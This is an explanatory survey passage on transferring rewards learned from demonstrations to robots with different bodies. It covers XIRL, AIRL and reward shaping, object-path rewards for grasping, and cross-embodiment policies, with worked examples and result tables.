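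Whether the expert's reward can transfer to a different body depends on what it measures. *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2019) remarks that two humanoids with different shapes need different reward functions to walk. The paper defines a reward on each body's own states and actions, and a score for particular knee angles is useless to a robot with longer legs. A reward for moving the centre of mass forward without falling may suit both robots, although they will need different policies to earn it and the right balance between speed and effort may differ.

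### Which terms should the learner keep?

In the hitting cost, the accuracy and speed terms describe what happens to the ball, so they belong to the task, while the effort term belongs to the person. Howard and colleagues suggest that where a person's reward counts the energy used by muscles, a robot's could count the electrical power used by its motors. In the hitting experiments, they replaced the wrist's torque with the robot's.

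This gives the effort term a meaning for the robot, but its weight still reflects how much speed the person would give up to avoid tiring a forearm. A robot plugged into the wall has little reason to make the same trade, while one with a nearly empty battery may need to save more energy than the person did. It makes more sense to keep the person's weights on the task terms and let the robot's owner choose the weights on power use and wear.

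It is safer, though, to include the terms for the expert's body, such as effort, when fitting the reward, and to replace them before training the learner. If the program left effort out of the fit, it might attribute a tired person's gentle hit to a preference for hitting gently, and the robot would learn that preference.

Comfort is harder to classify because it depends on whose comfort is meant. A bus driver who slows down before bends may be doing so for the passengers, and a self-driving bus should then do the same. A self-driving van with no passengers can take the bends faster, unless it is carrying fragile cargo. The recording of the driver looks the same whatever the reason for slowing down, so someone has to decide what the comfort term is for.

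When the reward is a weighted sum, a designer can replace some terms and keep others. For example, in computer animation, Lee and Popović's *Learning Behavior Styles with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* recovered rewards for normal, watchful and playful ways of avoiding obstacles, then changed the surroundings and the character's goal while keeping the terms for style. The character's body stayed the same, so this doesn't test transfer between bodies. It also kept the manner of moving, which is usually the part a designer would replace.

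Some terms in the expert's reward describe what the expert wants for personal use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that observes someone fetching coffee in the morning. Inverse reinforcement learning can correctly infer that the person wants coffee, but the robot should not want coffee for itself. They instead give the robot the fixed objective of maximising the person's reward, which it learns about from the person's behaviour.

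The reward should use a feature for whether the person has coffee, not whether the agent doing the task has it. When people fetch their own coffee, both are true at once, so the learner can't tell from the recording which one matters. The designer can make the distinction in advance by defining the features in terms of the person. This is easy when coffee is an explicit feature, but a reward computed by a neural network has no labelled coffee term to redefine.

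### Learning a mapping between bodies

The main rival to passing on a reward is to solve the correspondence problem with machine learning. Kim and colleagues train two translators. The first, f, turns the learner's state into an equivalent state of the expert. The expert's policy π_E chooses an action for that state, and the second translator, g, turns the action into one that the learner can carry out. The learner's policy is therefore

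π_L(s) = g(π_E(f(s))).

Training requires demonstrations from both bodies on a set of shared tasks. The demonstrations don't have to be synchronised, so one body can work more slowly than the other or start from a different position. The translators are trained so that the combined policy reproduces the learner's own demonstrations and the learner's translated movements look like the expert's. Kim and colleagues use discriminators to encourage this resemblance, as in adversarial imitation learning. For a new task, the learner then needs only the expert's demonstrations and no further practice.

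In one simulated test, the learner was a two-link arm and the expert a three-link arm. The shared tasks were reaching for various points, and the test tasks were reaching for 12 new points, placed as far as possible from the old ones, or pushing a block to a target. The translated demonstrations were about as useful as demonstrations by the learner's own body. A competing method that matched the expert's states did better, but unlike the translation method, it let the learner practise in a simulator.

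Kim and colleagues also prove when a translated policy is optimal for the learner. Roughly, the learner's actions must have effects that correspond to those of the expert's actions, and any behaviour that translates into optimal behaviour for the expert must also be optimal for the learner. The flower bed example fails the second condition when c = 3, because the robot's crossing translates naturally into the courier's crossing, which is optimal for the courier but not for the robot. Kim and colleagues note that if a task needs joints that only the expert has, there is no meaningful mapping and the robot can't imitate the task.

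So a mapping is useful when the expert's strategy still works well for the learner and the learner needs to limit its practice. Transferring the reward is more useful when the learner needs a different strategy, as the MACCEPA did. It also doesn't require demonstrations of shared tasks with the learner's body, although it does require a model of the expert's body.

Hudson and colleagues combine parts of both approaches. The robot's reward comes from a discriminator that compares its walk with the person's. A second component rescales and shifts each of the robot's features to compensate for differences such as arm length. The researchers kept this correction simple because a more powerful one might make a stumbling robot look like a good walker. The method doesn't require a model of the person's body.

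They tested it on three simulated humanoids, including one with a long right arm and a short left one, and a version of Boston Dynamics' Atlas. All three learned to walk steadily from a single human demonstration with the correction, but not reliably without it. They scored the walking with a separate reward for staying upright, matching the person's speed and saving energy. This is good evidence that a reward learned from human movement can train a different body. However, the reward favours resemblance to one recorded walk, so a robot couldn't learn from it when a very different gait would be better.

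### Humanoids in 2025 and 2026

Several recent humanoid projects transfer human movements instead of rewards. *Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion* (2025) surveys the options. Researchers often represent a person by a few tracked points on the body. Using fewer points, perhaps only the wrist, lets them transfer movements to very different robot hands, but the robot then often needs more demonstrations. Other methods learn the correspondence between points or convert the whole human recording into a recording of a robot. Researchers have also learned rewards from video for robots that handle objects.

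*Tokens of Motion* (2026) keeps a shared vocabulary of short movements fixed and gives each new robot its own decoder, which turns items from the vocabulary into movements for that body. The decoder learns from demonstrations by the robot and can then continue training on human movements, without matched pairs of human and robot recordings. This makes it easier to add a robot, but the decoder is trained to reproduce a given movement, and a different movement might suit the robot better.

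*Embodiment-Aware Inference-Time Search for Human Reaction Selection in Humanoid Retargeting* (2026) addresses this problem for robots that react to people. The most natural reaction for a human body may be awkward for a particular humanoid, and two humanoids may need different reactions. The method therefore searches several candidate reactions, judging each by how good it is as a human reaction and how feasible it is for the robot. The candidates are still human movements, so the robot can't discover a reaction outside that range, whereas the MACCEPA discovered its own way of hitting. But the robot's body now influences which movement it makes, as it would if the robot were training on a reward.

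## How does a robot learn to grasp and handle objects from a different hand?

Human hands and robot grippers differ a great deal, so grasping seems a natural use for a reward that passes from one body to another. In an early grasping experiment, however, the robot learned mostly from movements of its own arm. In 2015 Doerr, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Direct Loss Minimization Inverse Optimal Control*, taught a humanoid robot whose arm and hand have 11 joints between them. (Inverse optimal control is another name for inverse reinforcement learning, common among engineers who work with costs instead of rewards.)

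### Teaching an arm where to grasp

A planner computed the robot's movements by minimising a weighted sum of up to 25 cost terms, which penalised fast or jerky movement, joints close to their limits, unnatural postures and a tilted hand. Fixed constraints kept the arm away from obstacles and made it reach its goal. The program found the weights with one search inside another, as in the work on human walking paths. It planned the best movement for each of several sets of weights, measured how far key points on the arm and hand deviated from the demonstration, and sampled new weights around the sets that matched it best.

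The scale of the features was also a problem here. The weights ranged over more than six orders of magnitude, so the researchers had to rescale them first. They found the scaling factors by adjusting the weights by hand until the arm moved smoothly.

To demonstrate complete movements, such as sliding the hand along a table, a person held and moved the robot's arm while the motors cancelled its weight. The expert therefore demonstrated with the learner's own arm. Guiding so many joints is awkward and produces jerky recordings, so Doerr and colleagues also used partial demonstrations. In one experiment, they sketched the path the hand should take around an obstacle. For grasping, they specified only the point where the hand should take hold.

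The grasping experiment used three upright objects about 60 centimetres tall. Its cost terms favoured points that were away from the top and bottom, near the centre of mass, and where the object had a certain width. The demonstrated points were near each object's bulge and not far from its centre of mass. In one case, the centre of mass was 35 centimetres up and the chosen point was at 40. The robot learned to reach within a few millimetres of the demonstrated points. After adding an upward pull to the planner, the researchers reran the search with the same demonstrations, and the hand returned to the right place.

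These results measure how close the hand came to the chosen point, not how often the robot lifted the object. The person also supplied more than the demonstrations. *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) notes that the goal position was a known constraint in this work, and that manually designed features add considerable engineering effort.

A grasp point is a location on the object, so a person's grasp could also have supplied it. But the best point depends on the hand that will use it. A bulge that fits a large robot hand may be too wide for a small gripper, and none of the cost terms for the grasp point compares the object's width with how far the hand can open.

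### Scoring the object instead of the hand

A reward based only on how the object moves does not depend on the hand. If a person lifts a mug onto a shelf and a robot moves the mug along the same path, the robot has done the same job, however its fingers moved.

Lum, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap with Sim-to-Real RL using One Human Demonstration*, built a system on this idea. They scan the object and its surroundings to make a simulated copy, then record one video of a person doing the task with a camera that also measures depth. Software tracks the object's position and orientation through the video. The robot then practises in the simulation, and at each moment t it earns

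r = exp(−α·d).

Here d is the object's distance from its position at the corresponding moment of the video, and α sets how quickly the reward falls as d grows. To include orientation, the program attaches three imaginary points to the object, each a distance L from its centre along a different axis, and adds up the three points' distances from their positions in the video.

Suppose L is 10 centimetres. If the mug is 5 centimetres out of place but facing the right way, each point is off by 5 centimetres and d is 15. If the mug is in the right place but turned by 90 degrees about its vertical axis, two of the points are each off by about 14 centimetres and d is about 28. A larger L gives orientation more weight in d. For an object that looks the same from every side, the researchers can move or remove points so that turning it does not increase d.

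The program uses only one pose of the person's hand, the one just before the object starts to move, and converts it into a similar pose for the robot. This reduces the correspondence problem to a single pose, and the conversion needn't be exact, because the robot can improve on it. Each practice attempt starts from the converted pose, so the robot doesn't have to discover from scratch which side of the object to approach.

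The finished policies ran on a real Kuka arm with a four-fingered Allegro hand, without further training. The tasks included pouring from a pitcher, pivoting a box against a wall and putting a plate in a dish rack. Lum and colleagues report that their system outperformed a replay of the demonstrated movement, adjusted to the object's position, by 55 per cent, and imitation learning with artificially varied copies of the demonstration by 68 per cent. The second comparison somewhat favours the new system, because imitation learning usually uses many more demonstrations. The comparison with replay is more informative, since replay also needs only one demonstration.

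The researchers chose the form of this reward in advance and took only the path from the video. Atkeson and Schaal did much the same with the pendulum in 1997. Lum and colleagues considered inverse reinforcement learning, but they write that inferring a reward from human videos typically takes about 100 demonstrations.

### Five pens and two fingers

Abbeel and Ng object that path-tracking rewards suit only tasks of following a path, and this objection also applies to rewards for tracking an object's path. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of putting five pens into a cup. A person can scoop them up all at once, but a two-fingered gripper may have to take them one at a time, so the pens may follow different paths into the cup.

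They also filmed people moving five pens into one cup and then into another, using bare hands and six different tools. The task took 10.8 seconds on average with a whole hand, 27.8 with tweezers and 38.1 with a pair of clamps. Suppose a reward is based on how closely each pen's position matches its position at the same moment in the whole-hand video. After 11 seconds, every pen in that video is in the second cup, but someone using tweezers is only about 40 per cent of the way through. From then on, the tweezer user loses reward at every moment, even if they move all the pens in the end.

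Slowing down the video of the hand doesn't fix this, because the pens still travel together at any speed. So an object's path is independent of the hand only if the other hand could have moved the object along it. All the videos do share a few moments, such as when the table is empty and all the pens are in the first cup.

### Learning what progress looks like

XIRL, which stands for cross-embodiment inverse reinforcement learning, finds these shared moments without anyone labelling them. It works in four steps:

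1. Collect videos of several bodies doing the same task successfully. The program needs only the pictures, not the actions.
2. Train a neural network, the encoder, to turn each picture into a short list of numbers called an embedding. Pictures that show the same amount of progress should get similar embeddings, whichever body is in them.
3. Average the embeddings of the final frames to get a goal embedding, and define the reward as closeness to it.
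4. Train a new body to earn this reward by trial and error.

Step 2 uses temporal cycle-consistency, which checks whether a round trip between two videos ends where it began. The program picks frame t of one video and compares its embedding with the embedding of every frame in a second video. It then averages the second video's embeddings, weighting a frame at distance x in proportion to exp(−x²), so the closest frames count most. It compares this average with the first video's embeddings and uses the same kind of weights to compute an average frame number μ. The error is (μ − t)², and training adjusts the encoder to reduce it.

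In an invented example, each embedding is a single number. A video of a hand has three frames, with embeddings 0, 2 and 4, and a video of a gripper has five, with embeddings 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Matching the hand's second frame to the gripper's video gives an average embedding of 2. Matching that average back to the hand's video gives the second frame again, so the error is zero.

Now suppose the encoder mostly encodes which body is in the picture and places all the gripper's frames at 10. Every trip then goes to 10 and returns to the hand's third frame, the closest one. The error is 1 for a trip from the second frame and 4 from the first. Placing all the frames of both videos at the same point doesn't help either, because every trip then returns to the middle frame. To keep the error low, the encoder has to arrange the frames by progress.

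With the encoder φ fixed, the reward for a state s is

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ,

where g is the goal embedding and κ is a scale based on how far the first frames are from the goal. In the example, g is 4. A learner whose picture lands at 0 gets −16/κ, and one whose picture lands at 3 gets −1/κ. The formula has no clock in it, so a slow gripper doesn't fall behind a schedule set by a fast hand.

XIRL also needs no model of the expert's dynamics, unlike the transfer of the courier's preferences or the wrist's objective. It can do without one because it assumes that every video ends in success, so the final frames show what the expert wanted. As a result, the reward captures little besides progress toward that outcome. Someone might carry a knife across a kitchen with the blade pointing down for safety, but the final frame shows only a knife on a table, so the learner gets no clear reason to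 hold the knife the same way.

### Sweeping with a stick or a gripper

Zakka and colleagues tested the method in X-MAGICAL, a simulated two-dimensional world where the learner has to push three blocks into a target zone. The learner's body is a short, medium or long stick, or a round gripper with two arms. All four bodies can turn and move forwards and backwards, and the gripper can also open and close. The long stick can sweep up all three blocks at once, while the short stick and the gripper often have to move the blocks one at a time.

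| Body | Average length of demonstrations (long stick = 1) | Training steps for the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Long stick | 1.0 | 75,000 |
| Medium stick | 1.2 | 225,000 |
| Short stick | 1.7 | 500,000 |
| Gripper | 2.3 | 500,000 |

Each body had 1,000 demonstrations. In each of four experiments, repeated five times, the researchers learned the reward from three bodies and used it to train the fourth. The fourth body learned significantly faster with XIRL than with three other learned rewards. One of those came from a classifier that judges whether an image looks like the final frame of a demonstration. Another was based on the assumption that all bodies work at the same speed, which is wrong here.

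Zakka and Zeng's (2022) post about the work, *Robot See, Robot Do*, puts the advantage at roughly two to four times less practice. Its introduction gives this figure for new bodies, but a caption gives it for the short stick and the gripper when the reward came from their own demonstrations, and only in comparison with some of the alternatives. It is safer to treat the figure as a rough guide.

The bodies learned at least as fast with XIRL's reward as with the true reward, which is the fraction of blocks in the zone. The true reward changes only when a block enters or leaves the zone, while XIRL's reward can rise as a block gets closer, and this more frequent feedback makes learning easier.

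The gripper is the most demanding case because its reward came entirely from demonstrations by stick-shaped bodies. Its result is good evidence that a reward can carry over to a body with a different shape and an extra action. But the world was flat and simple, and the demonstrators were programs trained on the true reward, which are more reliable demonstrators than people.

In another test, a simulated Sawyer arm learned to push a puck to a target from videos of real people pushing an object. According to Zakka and Zeng, it reached 80 per cent of full performance about 85 per cent faster than with an earlier method that required people to label matching frames by hand. For the pens, the researchers learned a reward and checked it on new videos. A video in which the pens stayed in the first cup ended with about half the reward of a successful one. No robot learned the pen task, and the 2021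 paper includes no training of real robots.

### When some demonstrations fail

Unlike maximum entropy, XIRL does not allow for experts' mistakes. In *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) tested what happens when some of its demonstrations fail. They used the same sweeping task but added random actions to the demonstrators' behaviour, so the videos ended with between none and all three of the blocks in the zone. They learned rewards from the short stick, the long stick and the gripper, then used them to train the medium stick.

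With XIRL, the medium stick couldn't get a single block close to the zone, even though the researchers had given the program correct examples of the goal. The likely cause is the round trip between videos, which matches the end of a failed video with the end of a successful one, so the encoder learns that both show a finished task. In one failed attempt, the predicted reward rose sharply although the learner had achieved nothing.

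Mattson and colleagues then added information about which videos were better, in three ways:

- Preference labels. For 5,000 pairs of videos, a label gives the better one. A network learns a reward directly from these labels, without an encoder or a goal.
- Buckets. Ratings sort about 600 videos into 18 groups of similar quality. XIRL then makes its round trips only within a group, so it never matches a failure with a success.
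- Triplets. The program ranks three videos at a time and trains the encoder so that better videos lie closer together.

The preference method assumes that the chance of preferring video A to video B is

P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)),

where R_A and R_B are the total predicted rewards of the two videos. If A's total is higher by 1, the predicted chance is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the network until these chances fit the labels. The two videos in a pair can show different bodies.

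The table shows the share of pairs that each learned reward ordered correctly, using 400 new videos of the medium stick. It also shows what the stick learned from each reward.

| Source of the reward | Pairs in the right order | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| XIRL, successful videos only | 84% | Pushed in all three blocks consistently |
| XIRL, mixed videos | 75% | Got no block close to the zone |
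| Preference labels, mixed videos | 85% | Much better, but below XIRL with successful videos |
| Buckets, mixed videos | 71% | Slightly below preference labels |
| Triplets, mixed videos | 67% | Poor |

The labels therefore recovered much, but not all, of the performance lost to the failed demonstrations. The reward from preference labels jumped when a block entered the zone but gave little guidance in between. It also gave little credit for blocks after the second, so the stick learned to push as many blocks as it could at once and didn't reliably return for the rest.

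The middle column doesn't reliably predict the last one. The bucket method ordered fewer pairs correctly than XIRL with mixed videos, yet the stick learned far more from it. A reward can rank most videos correctly and still be wrong in the few states that matter during training. So researchers can't validate a recovered reward just by checking it against recordings, which supports Arora and Doshi's advice to train a policy on the reward.

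A program generated all the labels and ratings from the true reward, so the experiment shows what labels can add when they are more consistent than real people's would be. The left-out body was also a fairly easy test, since a medium stick lies between the short and long sticks that supplied the reward.

### Following a prediction of human fingertips

Rewards based on objects or progress leave out how people use their fingers, which may be useful when the robot's hand resembles a human one. *Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion* describes a fingertip-based reward that doesn't require converting each human recording into a robot recording.

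The researchers first trained a network on 1,000 recordings of people handling objects. From the recent positions of the fingertips and the shape and position of the object, it predicts where the fingertips will go next. They then gave this network the positions of a robot's fingertips instead of a person's. Its output is a guess at what a person would do next from the robot's current position. The robot's reward has two main parts:

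r = −‖k̂ − k‖² + λ·r_task.

Here k̂ is the predicted position of the fingertips, k is their actual position, and λ weights a simple task reward. For lifting, the task reward is zero until the object is at least 10 centimetres above the table. The reward also includes a small penalty for energy use. The fingertip target depends on where the robot's hand is now, so the robot doesn't have to follow one recorded path. If it drifts, the network predicts how a person would continue from there.

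The researchers tested the reward on a simulated task called Grasp and Lift with three robot hands. The Allegro hand has four fingers and 16 joints, while the XHand and SVH hand have five fingers and 12 and 20 joints, respectively. All three used the same prediction network and learned to lift the object with high success rates. They did about as well as they did when trained with a detailed reward that engineers had written for the task. They learned almost nothing when trained with the task reward alone.

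Two other ways of using the human recordings also failed when combined with the simple task reward. One used a discriminator to make the robot's movements resemble human ones, and the other converted the recordings into robot movements and imitated those. Both had high success rates with the engineers' detailed reward, so they failed because the simple reward provides so little guidance.

The Allegro hand also learned to lift an object and drop it into a container, although no one does this in the human recordings. It did slightly worse on this task than with the engineers' reward. When the robot had to pick out one object from several, it learned faster with the predicted fingertips, because the network already indicated which object to reach for.

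All of this took place in simulation, and the reward requires a hand with fingertips that match a person's. It would help the two-fingered gripper with the pens very little, because the gripper would have no fingertips to match most of the predictions. A reward based on the object or on progress doesn't require matching fingertips.

### Inferred rewards and fixed ones

Researchers now use rewards based on object motion to train real robots from human videos. *X-Sim* (2025) also tracks an object in a video of a person and rewards a simulated robot for reproducing its motion. The trained robot then generates thousands of simulated camera images with matching actions, which are used to train a second policy that works from images alone. That policy runs on a real robot, and the system keeps adjusting for differences between real and simulated images.

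*Video2Sim2Real* (2026) likewise uses a single human video and a simulated copy of the scene. It extracts the motion of both the robot and the object as a starting point for learning, and adds a planner that avoids collisions when the objects are in new places. The paper reports that, on several everyday tasks, the method transfers from simulation to real robots better than existing techniques.

*EasyMimic* (2026) instead converts hand movements directly into robot actions, so it must again decide which movements correspond.

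The projects that extract a reward differ in how much of it they infer.

| Work | What the data determine | What the researchers fix | New body? | Learner tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doerr and colleagues | Weights of the cost terms | The terms and constraints | No | Real arm |
| Zakka and colleagues | Which pictures are close to the goal | Reward as closeness to the goal | Yes | Simulation |
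| Mattson and colleagues, preference labels | The whole reward, as a neural network | How rewards relate to preferences | Yes | Simulation |
| *Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion* | Predicted fingertip positions | Distance to the prediction, plus a task reward | Yes | Simulation |
| Lum and colleagues | Path of the object | Distance to the path | Yes | Real arm and hand |
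| *X-Sim* | Path of the object | Reward for reproducing the path | Yes | Real robot |

Only Doerr and colleagues use inverse reinforcement learning in the original sense of searching for a reward whose best policy resembles the expert's behaviour, and they didn't change the body between expert and learner. XIRL learns an important part of its reward but assumes what the expert's goal is. In the two projects here that used a reward from a human hand on a real robot, the researchers fixed the reward's form. This work is good evidence for passing on a goal instead of movements, but weaker evidence for inferring the goal with inverse reinforcement learning.

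### One policy for many robots

Another approach is to train a single policy on recordings pooled from many different robots. The policy receives a description of the robot it is controlling, such as its size, mass and limb lengths, and chooses actions to suit that robot. A new robot can then start from this policy instead of learning from scratch.

Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026) studied this approach in *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, using nine four-legged, six two-legged and one six-legged walking robots, all simulated. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from stored recordings without new practice. The recordings include the reward at each step, so the program can favour the better parts of a poor recording, whereas behavioural cloning copies everything.

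When trained on recordings of expert walking, the shared policy did as well as separate policies, with average scores of 63.4 and 63.3. The result was different when 70 per cent of each robot's data came from early in its training, before it could walk well.

| Robot | Separate policy | Shared policy |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2, four legs | 13.8 | 52.4 |
| Badger, four legs | 16.0 | 40.5 |
| ANYmal B, four legs | 48.0 | 47.8 |
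| Unitree H1, two legs | 54.5 | 6.0 |
| Unitree G1, two legs | 78.9 | 0.9 |
| Average of all 16 | 39.4 | 37.6 |

Some four-legged robots gained a lot from each other's data, while two of the two-legged robots almost stopped walking. Abe and colleagues attribute this to conflicting updates, where a change to the network that helps one robot can harm another. Robots whose updates agreed more with the others' tended to gain more (correlation 0.815), although only six robots changed enough to be included in that calculation. Across all pairs of robots, those with more similar bodies tended to have updates that agreed more (correlation 0.63).

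They therefore sorted the robots into groups with similar bodies and updated the policy for one group at a time, which raised the average from 37.6 to 52.0. Sorting them by type, mainly by number of legs, lowered the average to 34.5, so this obvious measure of similarity was a poor one. Grouping also gives the policy more updates. With the same number of updates, the ungrouped method reached 44.2, so the extra updates accounted for nearly half of the improvement to 52.0.

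Abe and colleagues tested only simulated walking and left handling objects to future work. Neither they, Zakka and colleagues, nor Mattson and colleagues compared a shared policy with a transferred reward. Lum and colleagues compared their reward with imitation learning, but from one demonstration rather than a large pool of robot data. The evidence on when each approach works better is therefore indirect.

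A shared policy of this kind needs recordings that include the robots' actions, which a video of a person doesn't contain. It works best when the recordings are good or come from similar bodies. In tests with three robots left out of the pool, each learned faster from its own recordings when it started from the shared policy. A reward based on an object or on progress can use a human video and lets the learner find its own strategy, but a learner with a new body has to practise, usually in a simulator. With XIRL, a training run took almost four hours for the gripper and less than half an hour for the long stick.

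The two approaches can also be combined. The 16 walking robots learned from rewards with the same components, but their designers could weight those components differently for each body.

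## When does a recovered reward still work under new dynamics?

A recovered reward can fail on a new body even if both bodies can measure every quantity it uses. In the stop-line example, the reward for slowing down 15 metres before the line makes the van overshoot, because that distance depends on the car's brakes, not on the goal. A mathematical result from 1999 explains how a reward can pick up such details of the expert's body.

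### Reward shaping

In that year Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to change a reward without changing the best policy. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula as

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. The potential Φ is any function that gives each state a number. At every step the agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Adding such terms to speed up learning is known as reward shaping. For example, a robot looking for a door can get a small reward for each step towards it and lose that reward if it steps back.

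Over a whole run, the added terms come to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

In the discounted sum of the added terms, everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). The agent can't change where it starts, so every policy's value shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other kind of added term is guaranteed to preserve the best policy under all dynamics.

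An expert who behaves optimally for r therefore also behaves optimally for r̂, so demonstrations can't show which of the two the expert has in mind. This is part of the basic ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning, and it would be harmless if the recovered reward kept the s′ in the formula, because the learner would then fill in the state that it actually reaches. But many programs learn a reward for each state and action, with no s′. For an expert whose actions have certain effects, the shaped reward then becomes

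r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s),

where T(s, a) is the state that the expert reaches by taking action a in state s. The expert's dynamics are now part of the reward.

### A learner with swapped actions

The smallest example has two actions. From the start, action 1 takes the expert to a goal worth 1 and action 2 to a dead end worth 0, and the task then ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, action 1 is worth 0.9 and action 2 is worth 0, so the expert takes action 1.

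Now let the potential of each state be its value to the expert, which is 0.9 for the start, 1 for the goal and 0 for the dead end. The shaped reward for action 1 is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and for action 2 it is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. At the goal, the potential of 1 cancels the reward of 1, so the only nonzero shaped reward is the penalty of 0.9 for taking action 2 at the start.

This action reward explains the expert's behavior perfectly. But suppose the learner's two actions are swapped, so that action 1 leads to the dead end and action 2 to the goal. The table shows the learner's expected return under three versions of the reward.

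| Reward | Action 1 (dead end) | Action 2 (goal) | Learner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action reward | 0 | −0.9 | Action 1, misses the goal |
| Shaped reward that keeps s′ | −0.9 | 0 | Action 2, reaches the goal |
| State-only reward: 1 at the goal | 0 | 0.9 | Action 2, reaches the goal |

The action reward amounts to an instruction not to take action 2. A learner trained on it copies the expert, as in behavioural cloning, but with much more work.

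Fu and colleagues show that an adversarial method tends to find this kind of reward if it can use any reward over states and actions. When training succeeds completely, the recovered reward is the expert's advantage function, which measures how much worse each action is than the best one under the expert's dynamics. This reward is good for imitating the expert with the expert's own body, but it is unreliable with any other body.

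### Rewards that depend only on the state

A simple precaution is to make the reward depend only on the state, not the action. Fu and colleagues call a recovered reward "disentangled" if it gives the same best policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a given set. They prove that when the true reward depends only on the state, a reward disentangled for all dynamics must also depend only on the state. They also prove a partial converse. If a state-only reward makes the expert's policy optimal, and the dynamics meet a further condition, that reward equals the true reward plus a constant and so works under any dynamics.

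To see why the converse holds, suppose the recovered reward differs from the true one by a shaping term with potential f. In state s the difference is γf(s′) − f(s). A state-only reward must have the same value whichever action the agent takes, so all the states the agent can reach from s in one step must have the same potential. The action reward in the example needs a potential of 1 for the goal and 0 for the dead end, so no state-only reward can contain it.

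The further condition extends this to all states. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If chains of links connect every pair of states, f must be the same in every state, and the shaping term is a constant.

The two-action example doesn't meet this condition because, although the goal and the dead end are linked, nothing leads back to the start. Suppose the program recovers a state-only reward of 0 at the start, −1 at the goal and −2 at the dead end. An expert who has to move still prefers the goal under this reward. A learner that can also wait at the start would stay there forever, because waiting gives a return of 0 and going to the goal gives −0.9. If the expert had also been able to wait but still moved, its behavior would have been inconsistent with this reward.

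The proof also has a gap when actions have uncertain effects, because then only the average potential of the next states must be the same for every action. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) describes a world that shows the problem, although the paper uses it to make a different point. The world has two states, 0 and 1, and every action leads to state 0 with 75 per cent probability. The two states are linked, so the condition holds. But an expert who likes state 1 and an expert who hates it behave identically, so a state-only reward with the wrong sign also explains the behaviour perfectly. The converse holds when every action has one certain outcome, but otherwise it needs a stronger condition.

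AIRL, the adversarial method that Fu and colleagues introduced, puts the idea into practice with two neural networks. The discriminator scores each step using

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The network g represents the reward, and h separately models any shaping. If the true reward depends only on the state and each action has a deterministic effect, then after successful training g equals the true reward and h equals the value of each state, both up to a constant. The learner with new dynamics uses g as its reward and discards h.

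### A changed maze and an ant with two disabled legs

Fu and colleagues first checked this in small random worlds with 16 states and four actions, where they knew the true reward. The state-only version recovered that reward. When they changed the dynamics, a policy trained on the state-only reward was optimal, while one trained on a state-and-action reward was only slightly better than acting at random.

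They then ran two harder simulations. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. The way round the wall was on the left during the demonstrations and on the right in the test. In the second, the expert was a four-legged "ant" that ran forwards, and the learner was the same ant with its two front legs shrunk and disabled.

The table gives the scores that Fu and colleagues report, averaged over five runs. Higher scores are better. GAN-GCL is an earlier adversarial method that evaluates whole trajectories instead of single steps.

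| What the learner received | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state-and-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-and-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Policy copied from GAIL | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only AIRL reward was almost as good as the true one. The state-and-action rewards and the copied policy sent the point along the old path, which the wall now blocked. With the state-only reward, the disabled ant turned to face forwards and crawled with its two hind legs, whereas the healthy ant had run sideways. None of the other methods moved the disabled ant forward.

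The ant is the better test for a new body, since it needed a different gait and learned one. But it scored only 41 per cent of what it did with the true reward, so the recovered reward reflected the general task but lost much of the detail. The GAN-GCL rows also show that a state-only reward isn't enough. Fu and colleagues say the method performed poorly even on the original tasks, so there was little to transfer.

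Restricting the reward to depend only on state can hurt performance when the dynamics don't change. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, AIRL scored 1,840 with a state-and-action reward and 892 with a state-only reward, using the same body throughout. The gap was much smaller on three other tasks. State-only rewards may do worse because these benchmarks usually penalize large joint movements, which a state-only reward can't do directly.

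### Repeating the ant experiment

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, repeated the disabled-ant test with a method that uses only the states the expert visits. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward, compares the states the policy visits with the expert's, and adjusts the reward to bring the two closer. The reward depends only on the state from the start, so the method doesn't need AIRL's second network.

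The disabled ant scored 141.1 with the reward from f-IRL and 145.5 with the reward from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method. Both rewards depend only on the state, and both scores are close to AIRL's 130.3. This suggests that restricting the reward to states matters more than the choice of algorithm, as long as the algorithm works.

That proviso matters for AIRL because Ni and colleagues copied the 130.3 from the original paper after failing to match the published performance in their own runs. In their separate tests on four standard walking and running tasks, AIRL earned almost nothing on three and 19 per cent of the expert's score on Half-Cheetah, even after extensive tuning. They had replaced the reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL with a newer one, which may account for part of the failure. Their table therefore compares their own runs with someone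 else's, which used a different training algorithm.

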